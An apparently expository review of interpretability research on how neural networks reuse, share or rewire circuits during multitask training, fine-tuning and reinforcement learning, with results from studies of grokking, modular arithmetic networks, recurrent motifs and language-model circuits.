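Soft prompts are a harsh test because the frozen model can't adjust to them, whereas ordinary fine-tuning could build the missing connections. The same skills also combined well with operations that the models had learned earlier and that were present during the skills' training. So a circuit that developed alongside the rest of a network may be easier to reuse than one added later.

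### Complexity relative to existing parts

*Grokking Can Be Steered* gives the clearest comparison. Networks starting from random weights learned multiplication in 1,200 passes through the data and subtraction in 1,410. Networks starting from a concentrated circuit for modular addition took 1,800 passes to learn multiplication and 640 to learn subtraction. No measure of complexity based only on the new task can predict this reversal. Subtraction uses the same periodic features as addition, but multiplication doesn't, so the existing circuit slowed the learning of multiplication.

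Even to learn subtraction, the network needed spare neurons to combine its existing features in a new way, although having the right features gave it a head start. When the researchers first removed its nearly unused neurons, which left its addition intact, learning subtraction took 1,204 passes instead of 652. Spare neurons gave no such advantage on the tasks described earlier that changed only the last step, so how much of the needed computation is missing seems to influence whether training mostly reuses a circuit or also recruits new parts.

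Complexity relative to existing parts is thus the better predictor of what training finds first. If training continues long enough, the weight norm a circuit needs can still determine whether it survives. Ungrokking shows this, since a complete and accurate general circuit was replaced by one that needed a smaller norm. Fine-tuning is usually short, so existing parts should matter more there.

Those parts are hard to count in advance. Some of Qu's models scored close to zero when asked to perform G by itself but used it correctly within longer solutions, so testing only the separate operations would have wrongly suggested that these models couldn't perform G.

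## When networks trained on many tasks develop shared parts

A network can reuse a computation for a later task only if it already has that computation in a usable form. Base models learn many tasks together, and could end up with a single addition circuit that they use for all problems involving addition, or with a separate circuit for each kind of problem.

Modularity, the usual term for this kind of organisation, covers two separate properties: specialisation, where different functions use different parts, and sharing, where a function uses the same part in every task that requires it. A network with two adders, each used only for its own set of sums, is perfectly specialised but has no sharing. Specialisation limits interference because training can change one function's weights without changing another's. Sharing reduces the amount of data needed because every example that involves addition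 improves the same adder.

### A network with two adders

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, tested for both properties by searching for the weights that each function needs. They trained a network, froze it, and then trained a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, using examples of one function only. Each weight $i$ has an adjustable number $l_i$, and the chance of keeping the weight rises with $l_i$. Training the mask minimises

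$$L_{\text{function}} + \alpha\sum_i l_i$$

so a weight tends to survive only if the function needs it. The choice is all-or-nothing because a mask that could rescale weights might build a new function instead of finding an existing one. Inverting the finished mask deletes the weights that the function needed, and accuracy on a second function then shows whether that function depended on them too.

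In one experiment, networks added or multiplied two numbers, using the same input and output units for both operations and an extra input to indicate which one to perform. The operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle ones. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so their Jaccard overlap could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 0.26, even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights. But keeping only one operation's weights gave other evidence of specialisation. A feedforward network, which passes its input through the layers once, then tended to perform that operation even when the input indicated the other one. An LSTM, a recurrent network that feeds its activations back into itself over many steps, tended to give invalid answers, so its two operations were more entangled.

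The second experiment tested sharing by having the networks compute $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate input and output units for each sum. The feedforward network received one pair at a time, with zeros in place of the other, so it could have used the same weights for both sums.

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Those needed for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
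| Feedforward | Those needed for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Those needed for $a+b$ | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Those needed for $c+d$ | 99% | 2% |

These networks learned to add separately for each of the two sums. If they had used a shared adder, deleting it would have ruined both sums. The LSTM could have computed the sums one after the other with the same weights, but it kept them separate even when it received the pairs one at a time.

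Training on the tasks one at a time made little difference. Csordás and colleagues trained a feedforward network on a series of handwritten-digit tasks, each with the pixels scrambled differently. Only the first layer needs to differ between tasks, because it can undo the scrambling. The researchers gave each task a fresh first layer, froze the weights in later layers that previous tasks used, and reset the rest. The network mostly used free weights for each new task and reused old ones only once the free ones ran out. When the researchers gave the masks a strong initial preference for old weights, the later layers did share a good deal, so a shared solution existed that training didn't find without help.

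Their explanation is that routing is hard to learn. To reuse the first adder, a network has to deliver $c$ and $d$ to it in the same form as $a$ and $b$, then send the answer to different output units. In a standard network, the weights that carry the numbers also transform them. The theory of diagonal networks suggests a further reason, which is that a strong old path gets large updates only if the new task's inputs reach it in a useful form. An untrained first layer doesn't deliver them in that form. Lippl and Lindsey's joint-training penalty favours sharing, but both of their tasks read the same input features, so the network has no routing to learn.

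Csordás and colleagues concluded that sharing depends more on whether tasks have common inputs and outputs than on whether their operations are similar. Later studies of larger models have mostly supported their finding on specialisation. *Break It Down* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023) applied a similar mask method to image and language models trained on rules with two parts, such as "one shape is inside the other and touches it". Many of the models computed the two parts in separable sets of weights, though the separation was seldom perfect. Pretraining made the separation more consistent in language models. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) studied much larger language models and found that the top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% when the tasks were in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, and by 3.0% when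 they were in different domains.

### One memory for many tasks

Research on recurrent networks has found much more sharing. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks on 15 tasks like those neuroscientists give to people and animals. In MemoryPro, the network receives a direction on a circle, the input disappears, and after a delay the network has to report it. MemoryAnti is the same except that the correct answer is the opposite direction. Each task has its own "rule input", which is on during that task and off during the others.

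The network's state $h$, the list of all its units' activations, changes at each step according to

$$h_{t+1} = 0.8\,h_t + 0.2\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{rec}}h_t + W_{\text{in}}u_t + b\right)$$

where $u_t$ holds the inputs, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, and noise is left out. While the inputs stay constant, some states are fixed points, meaning that the update leaves them where they are. During the delay in MemoryPro, the fixed points formed a ring. Nearby states move towards the ring but hardly slide along it, so the state's position on the ring records the direction. This is called a ring attractor. During the delay it lay at right angles to the output weights, which therefore couldn't read it. When the signal to respond arrived, the ring tilted and the output weights picked up the position.

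Driscoll and colleagues use the term dynamical motif for a recurring pattern of activity, like this one, that carries out a particular computation. To test whether two tasks shared a motif, they gradually changed the rule input from one task's setting to the other's and tracked the fixed points. Between MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the ring moved smoothly without breaking up. The network handled the difference between the tasks while the direction was still visible, then stored the direction of the required response on the same ring. Other tasks only required the network to remember which half of the circle a direction fell in, and these shared a different memory with two stable points.

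A smooth path is good evidence of sharing, but a break doesn't prove that two motifs are separate, since a different path between the rule inputs might have connected them. As a further check, silencing a group of units active in delayed responses impaired performance on tasks with a delayed response and left the others largely intact.

Networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so limited capacity doesn't explain the sharing. By contrast, the network that learned scrambled digits shared weights only when it had run out of capacity.

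To test how a trained network learns a new task, Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, then froze everything but the weights from MemoryAnti's rule input. In a network of 256 units, this leaves 256 trainable weights and 65,536 frozen recurrent weights. The trainable weights add a constant input to each unit, which can steer the network's state towards one existing motif or another. Changing them can't worsen performance on the old tasks, because MemoryAnti's rule input is off during those tasks.

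The networks learned MemoryAnti under these conditions. Earlier training on two tasks, one requiring responses in the opposite direction and one requiring memory, worked about as well as earlier training on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never been trained to respond in the opposite direction learned MemoryAnti much more slowly or not at all. Some of them eventually formed a new motif for reversing the direction, through the rule input alone, and still reused their existing memory motif. When the researchers held out each of the 15 tasks in turn, earlier training on the others helped the networks early in learning nearly all of them. Two tasks that required comparing a pair of directions relied on motifs that no other task used. The networks never learned these two tasks as well as networks trained on one of them alone with all weights free.

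This shows that old motifs can be enough for a new task, but gradient descent might still change them if it could update every weight, as it can in ordinary fine-tuning.

### Sparsity and the number of uses

The form of the weight penalty affects how many weights a function is spread over. If training adds a penalty of $|w|^p$ for each weight, then $p = 2$ and $p = 1$ give the ℓ2 and ℓ1 preferences familiar from diagonal networks. The ℓ2 penalty spreads a function over many weights, and the ℓ1 penalty tends to set useless weights to zero. Setting $p = 0.5$ concentrates the function in fewer weights more strongly, since the penalty is 1 for one weight of size 1 and 1.41 for two weights of size 0.5.

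In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) varied this penalty in networks with three hidden layers that learned five calculations together: $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$. They switched off each weight in turn to measure its effect on each calculation. In the selective-retention test, they kept only the weights that mattered most for one calculation, at most about a quarter of each layer, and switched off the rest.

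With no penalty, the retained weights only partly preserved the calculation. With a strong $p = 1$ penalty, a much smaller set kept accuracy close to that of the full network. A penalty with $p = 0.5$ also gave compact sets, while $p = 2$ gave larger sets that worked less well. Accuracy on the other four calculations fell, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because each calculation had its own output units, and removing the weights leading to the other calculations' outputs was bound to reduce their accuracy.

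Measurements inside the hidden layers are more convincing. Shi, Ouyang and Qian used a score that is higher when each important weight matters for fewer calculations. In the deepest hidden layer, the median score was 0.28 without a sparsity penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. The first layer stayed much less specialised, so the penalty produced separate parts near the output while earlier computation remained shared.

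The researchers also built $a(a+b)$ from the extracted parts without any retraining. In one version, they fed the adder's output into the multiplier. In the other, they added the results for $a^2$ and $ab$. With strong penalties, both versions did at least as well as the full network. But the researchers connected the parts by hand, a step that Csordás and colleagues found networks rarely learn.

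How often a network needs an intermediate result also affects whether it shares the computation. Suppose computing the result takes four connections. If $k$ outputs all use one shared unit, the total is $4 + k$ connections, while computing the result separately for each output takes $4k$. Sharing takes more connections for one output (5 against 4), but fewer for two (6 against 8) and for eight (12 against 32). If training favors using few connections, a network should therefore share results that it needs often and duplicate those it needs rarely.

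In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) found that ordinary training, even with a mild $p = 2$ penalty, did not produce compact shared parts in networks that learned logical functions. In one test, all 16 outputs depended on the same two intermediate results, which depended on the same three earlier ones. Hidden layers of three and two units were enough for the task, but wider networks used nearly all their units.

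Patil and colleagues pruned the network by repeatedly removing the least important units and retraining for as long as accuracy held up, then did the same with individual connections. Removing connections alone usually found the two shared units but missed the group of three, possibly because early pruning had cut some connections from every unit, leaving none able to combine all the inputs. Pruning units before connections recovered both groups, and did so more reliably when more outputs used the two intermediate results.

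Other pressures can also make networks modular. *Growing Brains* trained recurrent networks with a method that encourages short connections, and reports that units with similar functions ended up close together and connected to one another. In *Task-structured Modularity Emerges in Artificial Networks and Aligns with Brain Architecture*, recurrent networks became more modular when they learned several tasks, especially when the tasks exceeded their capacity, and were most modular when they learned the tasks one after another. That result is about structure, which isn't a reliable guide to function. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* reports that separating a network into modules generally doesn't guarantee that the modules specialise, except when the separation is extreme.

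### Why some networks share and others duplicate

The two main results conflict less than they seem to. Driscoll's 15 tasks all used the same stimulus inputs and response outputs, and Csordás and colleagues would expect sharing under those conditions. The two sums shared neither inputs nor outputs. But common inputs can't be the only cause of sharing, because Turner and Barak's *The Simplicity Bias in Multi-Task RNNs* found that recurrent networks still tended to share attractors on tasks designed to minimise the influence of correlated inputs and outputs.

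Recurrence probably helps because the same weights act at every step, which gives states that begin in different places time to reach the same attractor. But recurrence isn't sufficient, since the LSTM that learned two sums was also recurrent. The studies also measured different things. A mask identifies individual weights, while a ring attractor is a pattern in the activity of many units, so two tasks could share the pattern while depending on partly different weights.

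Patil and colleagues distinguish reusing a result from reusing an operation. Reusing a result means computing something once and letting several later steps read it. Reusing an operation means applying it to different inputs, as a single adder would to compute both $a+b$ and $c+d$. Only reusing an operation requires routing. Pruning and sparsity penalize duplicates, which can encourage a network to share results, but they don't supply the routing that a shared operation needs.

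One solution is to use a separate network for routing. In *Compositional Meta-Learning Through Probabilistic Task Inference*, Bakermans, Tano and colleagues (2025) built a model in which a gating network selects which of several small recurrent networks is active. Each small network learned one way of shifting a list of numbers. Given a single example of a new sequence of shifts, the model inferred which networks to use and in what order, without changing any weights. A standard recurrent network with the same inputs could not learn even the training tasks. With an extra input that identified the task, it did well on the training tasks but needed retraining for new ones.

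Language models fall somewhere in between. All text enters through the same input layer, the same weights process every position, and attention can move information between positions, so routing should be easier than it was for the two sums. De Varda and colleagues found partial overlap between sums written in digits and in words, which fits this but also suggests that different formats can still lead to partly separate mechanisms.

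### Predictions for a task added later

Suppose a network that can add ordinary numbers is then trained to add Roman numerals. If the new inputs don't reach the existing adder in a form it can use and the network has spare capacity, the results on double addition predict that it will build a second adder. The original would survive, but the network would learn slowly, and later corrections to one adder wouldn't improve the other. If the network already converts both kinds of numeral into the same internal form, the transfer test predicts that it will learn quickly with few changes. An adder that many earlier tasks relied on should also be more likely to exist as a single part, although Patil and colleagues tested this within one task and not on later tasks.

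The sparsity results suggest that a new task would share the early layers and need its own weights in the later ones. This is also untested, because Shi, Ouyang and Qian trained all their tasks together from the start.

A task that needs a new motif carries more risk if the recurrent weights are free to change. Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026), in *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, studied the moment at which such a motif forms. In one simple case, a single number $x$ follows

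$$x_{t+1} = (1+\mu)\,x_t - x_t^3$$

where training controls $\mu$. While $\mu$ is slightly negative, $x$ always settles at zero. Once $\mu$ becomes positive, $x$ settles at either $\sqrt{\mu}$ or $-\sqrt{\mu}$, so it can now remember a choice between two options. These resting points move at a rate of $1/(2\sqrt{\mu})$ as $\mu$ changes, which is 5 when $\mu$ is 0.01 and 50 when $\mu$ is 0.0001. Near the transition, tiny changes in the weights therefore have very large effects, almost all in one direction.

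Gradient descent then mostly changes the network along that direction. Tasks that benefit from the change improve quickly, while others improve more slowly or get worse. Hazelden and Shea-Brown trained a network to produce both a steady state and a repeating cycle, and their theory correctly predicted which would improve or worsen near most of the isolated transitions. Freezing the recurrent weights, as in Driscoll's transfer test, protects the old tasks from this disturbance but limits how well the network can learn a task that needs a new motif.

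## What fine-tuning does to circuits in language models

Freezing a network's old weights protects its old circuits, but developers usually adjust every layer when they fine-tune a language model. Researchers study how this affects circuits by finding one in the base model and looking for it again after fine-tuning. Some report that the old circuit is still there and works slightly better, while others report that training rewired it. Circuit searches can be unreliable at the level of whole components, which may explain part of the disagreement.

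### One circuit in four models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how models keep track of objects. Each prompt lists what is in seven boxes, with statements like "The apple is in Box F", and ends with an unfinished sentence like "Box F contains the". Llama-7B names the right object 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

The researchers used path patching to identify a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. Heads at the earlier mention of the box gather information about that part of the list. Heads at the later mention compute the correct object's position, and heads at the last word receive that position. The remaining heads attend to the object in that position and copy it into the answer. To check that the middle two groups encode the object's position rather than its name, the researchers replaced those heads'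 activations with activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object. The model then output the third object in the original prompt's list.

They kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B and replaced the output of every other head with its average:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
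| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

LoRA reduces the memory and compute needed for fine-tuning by freezing the original weights and training a small correction to each weight matrix. Random circuits with the same number of heads scored at most 1%.

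The old circuit remained after arithmetic training, but it changed. The same 72 heads scored 6 or 7 points higher in FLoat and Goat than in Llama, and the other 9 or 10 points of the improvement depended on heads outside the circuit. New searches in these two models found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads and performed the same functions. The tests left every MLP block running, so they couldn't detect changes in those blocks.

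To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. They ran the base model and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt, then copied the outputs of chosen heads from the fine-tuned model into the base model. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped considerably.

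This could only work if both models encoded the information in a compatible form, which is good evidence that training kept the old features. It doesn't show which weights improved, because a head's output also depends on the outputs of earlier layers.

Goat and FLoat were trained on arithmetic, but the circuit studied tracks objects in boxes. The experiment therefore shows what happened to a skill that improved as a side effect of training, but not what happened to the models' arithmetic circuits.

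### Thin wrappers around old skills

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied the trained task itself, in small transformers whose abilities they had chosen. They compiled some models from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, the base model had learned to count the a's in a string, but only 0.1% of its counting examples involved counting b's. They then fine-tuned it to count b's, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a.

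The model got the right answers on these strings but did badly on strings that broke the pattern. It had apparently kept counting a's and learned to add one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and reduced its accuracy on b's. A simple readout trained on the model's intermediate activations could still recover the number of a's.

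They then retrained the fine-tuned models to count a's. Models that had often counted b's during pretraining recovered the skill within 100 to 1,000 steps, and those that had rarely done so took about 3,000. A control model that had first learned only to count b's needed 4,500 steps to master a's, and did so only at the higher of two learning rates. The old skill therefore gave a clear head start, though a smaller one for the models that had rarely counted b's, where the wrapper was clearest.

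At the higher learning rate, a tenth of the average pretraining rate, the readout recovered less of the old count when the model had rarely been trained to count b's. In the compiled models, the same rate could also shift attention away from the a's, but only when the data contained no shortcut. This fits the evidence that higher learning rates overwrite more old features.

Jain and colleagues repeated the revival test on models that write short children's stories. The models had learned to include plot twists, and the researchers then fine-tuned them to leave twists out. Some versions of the fine-tuning barely worked, so the fairest comparison uses the version that cut twists to 12% of stories, the same rate as in a control model pretrained without any twists.

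| Steps of training to write twists | Fine-tuned model, higher rate | Fine-tuned model, lower rate | Control model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

The fine-tuned models relearned faster, and the control model eventually caught up. The measurements are noisy. In another version of the fine-tuning, the share of stories with twists fell from 88% after 30 steps to 50% after 300. Still, the faster relearning shows that something useful remained from the old ability, which is why Jain and colleagues warn that unrelated training could accidentally remove a safety wrapper.

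### Breaking a circuit and repairing it

Training on data that contradict an old skill can change the old computation itself, whereas a wrapper leaves it running. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, showed this with the names task in GPT-2 Small. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name, which was 3.55 in the base model.

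They first fine-tuned the model on correct examples. The gap grew to 11.56 after three passes through the data and 26.83 after a hundred. New heads joined the circuit and performed the same functions as the old ones, but after a hundred passes they contributed only about 0.41 to the gap. Nearly all the improvement came from the original heads, which had become much stronger. Training even strengthened the heads that lower the score of the right name.

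Chhabra and colleagues then trained the base model on examples that gave the repeated name as the answer. After five passes, the gap had fallen to −11.06. The mover heads, which normally copy the right name, now favoured the repeated one. The heads that had counteracted the movers began to suppress the repeated name instead. The inhibition heads, which normally steer the movers away from the repeated name, no longer had much effect.

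Another corrupted dataset replaced the answer with a random name that did not appear in the prompt. After three passes, the circuit had largely broken down, but the model's top answer to one test prompt was still the correct one, "Mary". It scored 21.70, while "Elizabeth", which was not in the prompt, scored 21.40 and three other absent names were close behind. Here the researchers traced the damage to the inhibition heads, which had begun to steer the movers away from both names in the prompt.

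Retraining on correct examples repaired both kinds of damage within a few passes. The original heads returned to their old roles and became stronger than in the base model. A circuit that compares years went through the same sequence of strengthening, damage and recovery.

This is modification, since the heads themselves had changed what they did. It is harder to tell whether recovery used traces of the old circuit, because the experiment had no control like the one in the counting study. The mover heads may simply be well placed to relearn the task.

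### Arithmetic that the base model couldn't do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for rewiring. They wanted tasks on which fine-tuning makes a large difference, so they chose arithmetic problems that small models do badly on: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, continuing a number sequence, finding a least common multiple, and evaluating a linear function. Before fine-tuning, accuracy was lowest on sums with numbers up to 500 (9.9%) and highest on sums with numbers up to 100 (46.9%). Fine-tuning all the weights raised the scores to between 63.6% and 100%.

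They treated each model as a graph. A node is an attention head or an MLP block, and an edge is a path along which one node's output feeds into another. Using integrated gradients, they scored every edge and kept the top 5%. They repeated the search at a series of checkpoints during fine-tuning and measured the rate of change:

$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of nodes or edges in the initial circuit, $n$ is the number of intervals between checkpoints, and $c_i$ is the number of nodes or edges that change during interval $i$. For example, if a circuit starts with 1,000 edges and 100 nodes, and an average of 300 edges and 12 nodes change per interval, the rates are 30% for edges and 12% for nodes.

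On the three tasks that Wang and colleagues examined most closely, edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. New nodes appeared mainly in the middle and later layers, and edges changed most in the middle layers. The early layers changed little. Changes became smaller as accuracy improved, so the circuits seemed to be stabilizing. The same general pattern appeared with full fine-tuning and several less resource-intensive methods, and in three models with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. The largest model changed most.

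The changed edges appear to mark layers that matter for learning. Wang and colleagues gave more trainable weights to the five layers where edges had changed most, then fine-tuned the base model again. Accuracy on sums up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. Accuracy on sequences reached 92.2%, compared with 81.7% for random layers.

Wang and colleagues tested how well each circuit reproduced the full model's output, which in the base model was usually wrong. Comparing the base and fine-tuned circuits is therefore partly comparing a circuit that produces wrong answers with one that produces right ones. Some of the edges that disappeared may never have helped with arithmetic.

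### A task new to both networks

Comparing a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch also helps show what pretraining contributes. *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task* (Lin, 2024) makes this comparison using GPT-2 and a decision task from neuroscience. Each prompt gave numbers for motion to the left and right and for the colours green and red. A cue indicated whether to use motion or colour, and the model had to choose left or right according to which number was larger. The task was new to both networks, but the pretrained one needed only a tenth as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

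Lin then ablated each attention head in turn. The fine-tuned model depended on several heads in the middle and later layers, which were the same across fine-tuning settings. The model trained from scratch depended on heads in the first layer that attended to the numbers. The important heads in the fine-tuned model had no obvious connection to the task, so Lin suggests that they do general language processing and acquired their role in pretraining.

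That explanation is plausible but incomplete. A head that the model needs to produce any valid reply would also matter in this test, even if it had no part in comparing the numbers. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the model reuses general language mechanisms than that it reuses a decision-making circuit. It covers a single task, and Lin describes much of the evidence as qualitative.

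### Instruction tuning and reasoning training

More recent comparisons use somewhat larger models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) studies anchoring, in which an irrelevant number in the prompt pulls the answer towards it. It compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, all of which show the bias.

The top 5% of edges in a base model overlapped by 64% to 66% with the top 5% in its instruction-tuned version, nearly as much as the 66% to 71% overlap between low and high anchors within a single model. Despite this overlap, circuits didn't always work when transferred between versions. For low anchors in the base Qwen model, the model's own circuit recovered 0.917 of the effect, while the circuit from the instruction-tuned version recovered only 0.291. Circuits for high anchors often transferred well. Larger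 circuits also transferred much better than random ones, so tuning hadn't created an unrelated mechanism.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, examined models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Training on answers from a stronger model kept about two-thirds of the attention heads in the base circuit and all of its MLP blocks active, but also added many new heads. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions also added heads steadily. About half of these appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end of training.

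The new heads' role in reasoning is less certain. Removing some of them from a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, from 30% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. Removing similar heads from a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40% to 53.3%. The searches also compared the openings of answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with the base model's usual style, so some of the new heads may reflect a change in style rather than a new way to solve problems.

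*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) describes post-training as tuning a mechanism that the pretrained model already has for routing cues in a prompt. It also cites work in which models learned a useful skill, relying more on facts in the prompt, largely through mechanisms they already had.

### Does the base model's skill decide the outcome?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the earlier studies found reuse because their base models could already do the task or had trained on general data. If so, fine-tuning should strengthen a circuit that works and rewire one that doesn't. Llama's entity tracking, GPT-2's training on correct names, and the arithmetic results all fit this account.

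The counting experiments are the closest to a controlled test, because Jain and colleagues varied how often the new skill appeared in pretraining. When counting b's made up 10% or 30% of the counting examples in pretraining, fine-tuning improved that skill even if the shortcut worked on most of the new data. At 0.1%, fine-tuning usually put a wrapper around the model's ability to count a's. The model learned to count b's properly only if the learning rate was high enough and the shortcut sometimes failed. So an existing skill encouraged reuse, as expected, but when the skill was missing, fine-tuning first made the smallest adjustment it could to another skill.

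Lin's result also suggests this. The decision task was new to GPT-2, but fine-tuning still relied on attention heads that pretraining had probably shaped. Arithmetic may have required more rewiring because no small adjustment to an existing ability gives the right answer to every sum.

Having a skill doesn't guarantee that its circuit will survive fine-tuning, either. GPT-2 could already identify the right name before fine-tuning on corrupted examples reversed its mover heads. Those examples paired familiar inputs with different outputs, which caused the most forgetting in Hiratani's calculations. The anchoring results also don't fit the simple account well, since both versions of each model showed the bias but some of their circuits transferred badly.

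Starting accuracy is only a rough guide to what a model already has available. The arithmetic base model got 46.9% of the easiest sums right, not far below Llama's 66% on the box task, but its edges still changed much more than its nodes. A model with low accuracy may have most of the parts it needs but lack a reliable way to connect them, as Qu found with digit strings. Starting accuracy matters less than how much of the new computation the existing circuits can supply and whether the training data conflict with what those circuits already do.

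### How much depends on counting nodes or edges

Prakash and colleagues counted attention heads, while Wang and colleagues emphasised edges. The two studies disagree less about nodes than their conclusions suggest, since both found that most of the original nodes remained. The box-tracking circuit still more than doubled in size, from 72 heads to 175.

The edge results partly follow from the method, because a node stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its edges does. If 30% of edges dropped out at random, a node with ten edges would have about a six-in-a-million chance of losing them all. Edges will therefore nearly always change more than nodes, even if fine-tuning has no special effect on edges.

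Because the circuit's size is fixed at 5% of edges, an old edge has to leave whenever a new one enters, even if the old edge works exactly as before. Training that only added connections would therefore look like reorganisation. The rate of change also counts an edge twice if it leaves and later returns, so it measures turnover rather than distance from the base circuit.

Edges are still worth measuring. Owusu and colleagues found that circuits made of edges reproduced the anchoring effect much better than circuits made of nodes. With integrated gradients, average recovery across circuit sizes was 0.92 to 0.97 for edges and 0.60 to 0.71 for nodes. A network could also keep every head but compute something different by changing how the heads connect, and comparing only the heads would not reveal that change. But the anchoring study also shows that two circuits can share about two-thirds of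 their edges and differ greatly in how well they work when exchanged.

Whether circuits grow or shrink during fine-tuning also depends on the search used to find them. The circuits for boxes and names grew, whereas *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training roughly halved the size of the circuits its search found. Fine-tuning also concentrated importance in fewer edges in 23 of 32 comparisons.

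A large internal change does not identify the parts that matter either. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. The layers whose attention patterns changed most were often not the layers with the most important edges. Attention also changed less in a 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter model, whereas Wang and colleagues found that circuits changed more in larger models. Both findings could be right, because Li, Sen and colleagues measured changes in where heads attend, while Wang and colleagues measured changes in which edges ranked highest.

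Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one task usually reduced performance on a very different one, and that the loss was larger when the two tasks relied on more of the same components. Freezing the shared components during fine-tuning prevented some of the loss. This is direct evidence that training had changed components the other task needed, and that a list of components in common would have overstated how much of the old circuit survived.

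A test that Prakash and colleagues have already used could narrow the dispute over arithmetic. Researchers could run the base model's arithmetic circuit inside the fine-tuned model, keeping the circuit's edges fixed. If it recovered most of the new accuracy, fine-tuning would have strengthened old connections that only looked replaced in the rankings. If it failed while a newly found circuit of the same size succeeded, the case for rewiring would be much stronger.

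## Why reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning differ

Most of the circuit comparisons above used supervised fine-tuning. On-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own latest answers, usually preserves more of its old abilities than supervised fine-tuning does. Experiments on model outputs partly explain why, but there is much less evidence about circuits.

### Three possible answers

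Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", "four" or "5". It gives each answer $a$ a score, and the scores determine the probabilities $p_a$. A step of supervised fine-tuning on the example answer $a^*$ changes each score in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[a=a^*] - p_a$$

where the first term is 1 for the example answer and 0 for the others. A step of reinforcement learning, averaged over the model's own answers, changes each score in proportion to

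$$p_a\,(R_a - \bar R)$$

where the reward $R_a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\bar R$ is the model's current average reward. If the example answer is "four", the two methods start like this:

| Answer | Base probability | First push, supervised | First push, reinforcement | After fitting "four" completely | Nearest fully correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | 0.60 | −0.60 | +0.12 | 0 | 0.75 |
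| "four" | 0.20 | +0.80 | +0.04 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "5" | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.16 | 0 | 0 |

Supervised fine-tuning pushes "4" down three times as hard as "5", although "4" is correct. Reinforcement learning pushes both correct answers up, and pushes harder on the one the model already produces more often. An answer the model never produces gets no push, so reinforcement learning could not start learning digit-string problems that a model never solved.

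The last column is nearest to the base model in KL divergence. For new probabilities $q$ and base probabilities $p$, this is

$$D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_a q_a \ln\frac{q_a}{p_a}$$

Training the model to answer only "four" gives a divergence of 1.61 from the original model. Keeping "4" and "four" at their original ratio of three to one gives 0.22, and any other split gives more. *RL's Razor* proves that sampling from a model and keeping only the correct answers always produces this nearest solution. Repeatedly sampling, filtering and refitting converges to the nearest correct policy the model can represent, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

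Ordinary gradient steps follow this path only roughly. In the example, the upward gradient on "4" is three times that on "four", so "4" gradually displaces "four". If each answer had its own adjustable score, the ratio of "4" to "four" would be about ten to one when accuracy reached 99%. The divergence would then be 0.27, still far below 1.61, but the model would have partly lost a correct way of answering.

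### Distance from the base model as a predictor

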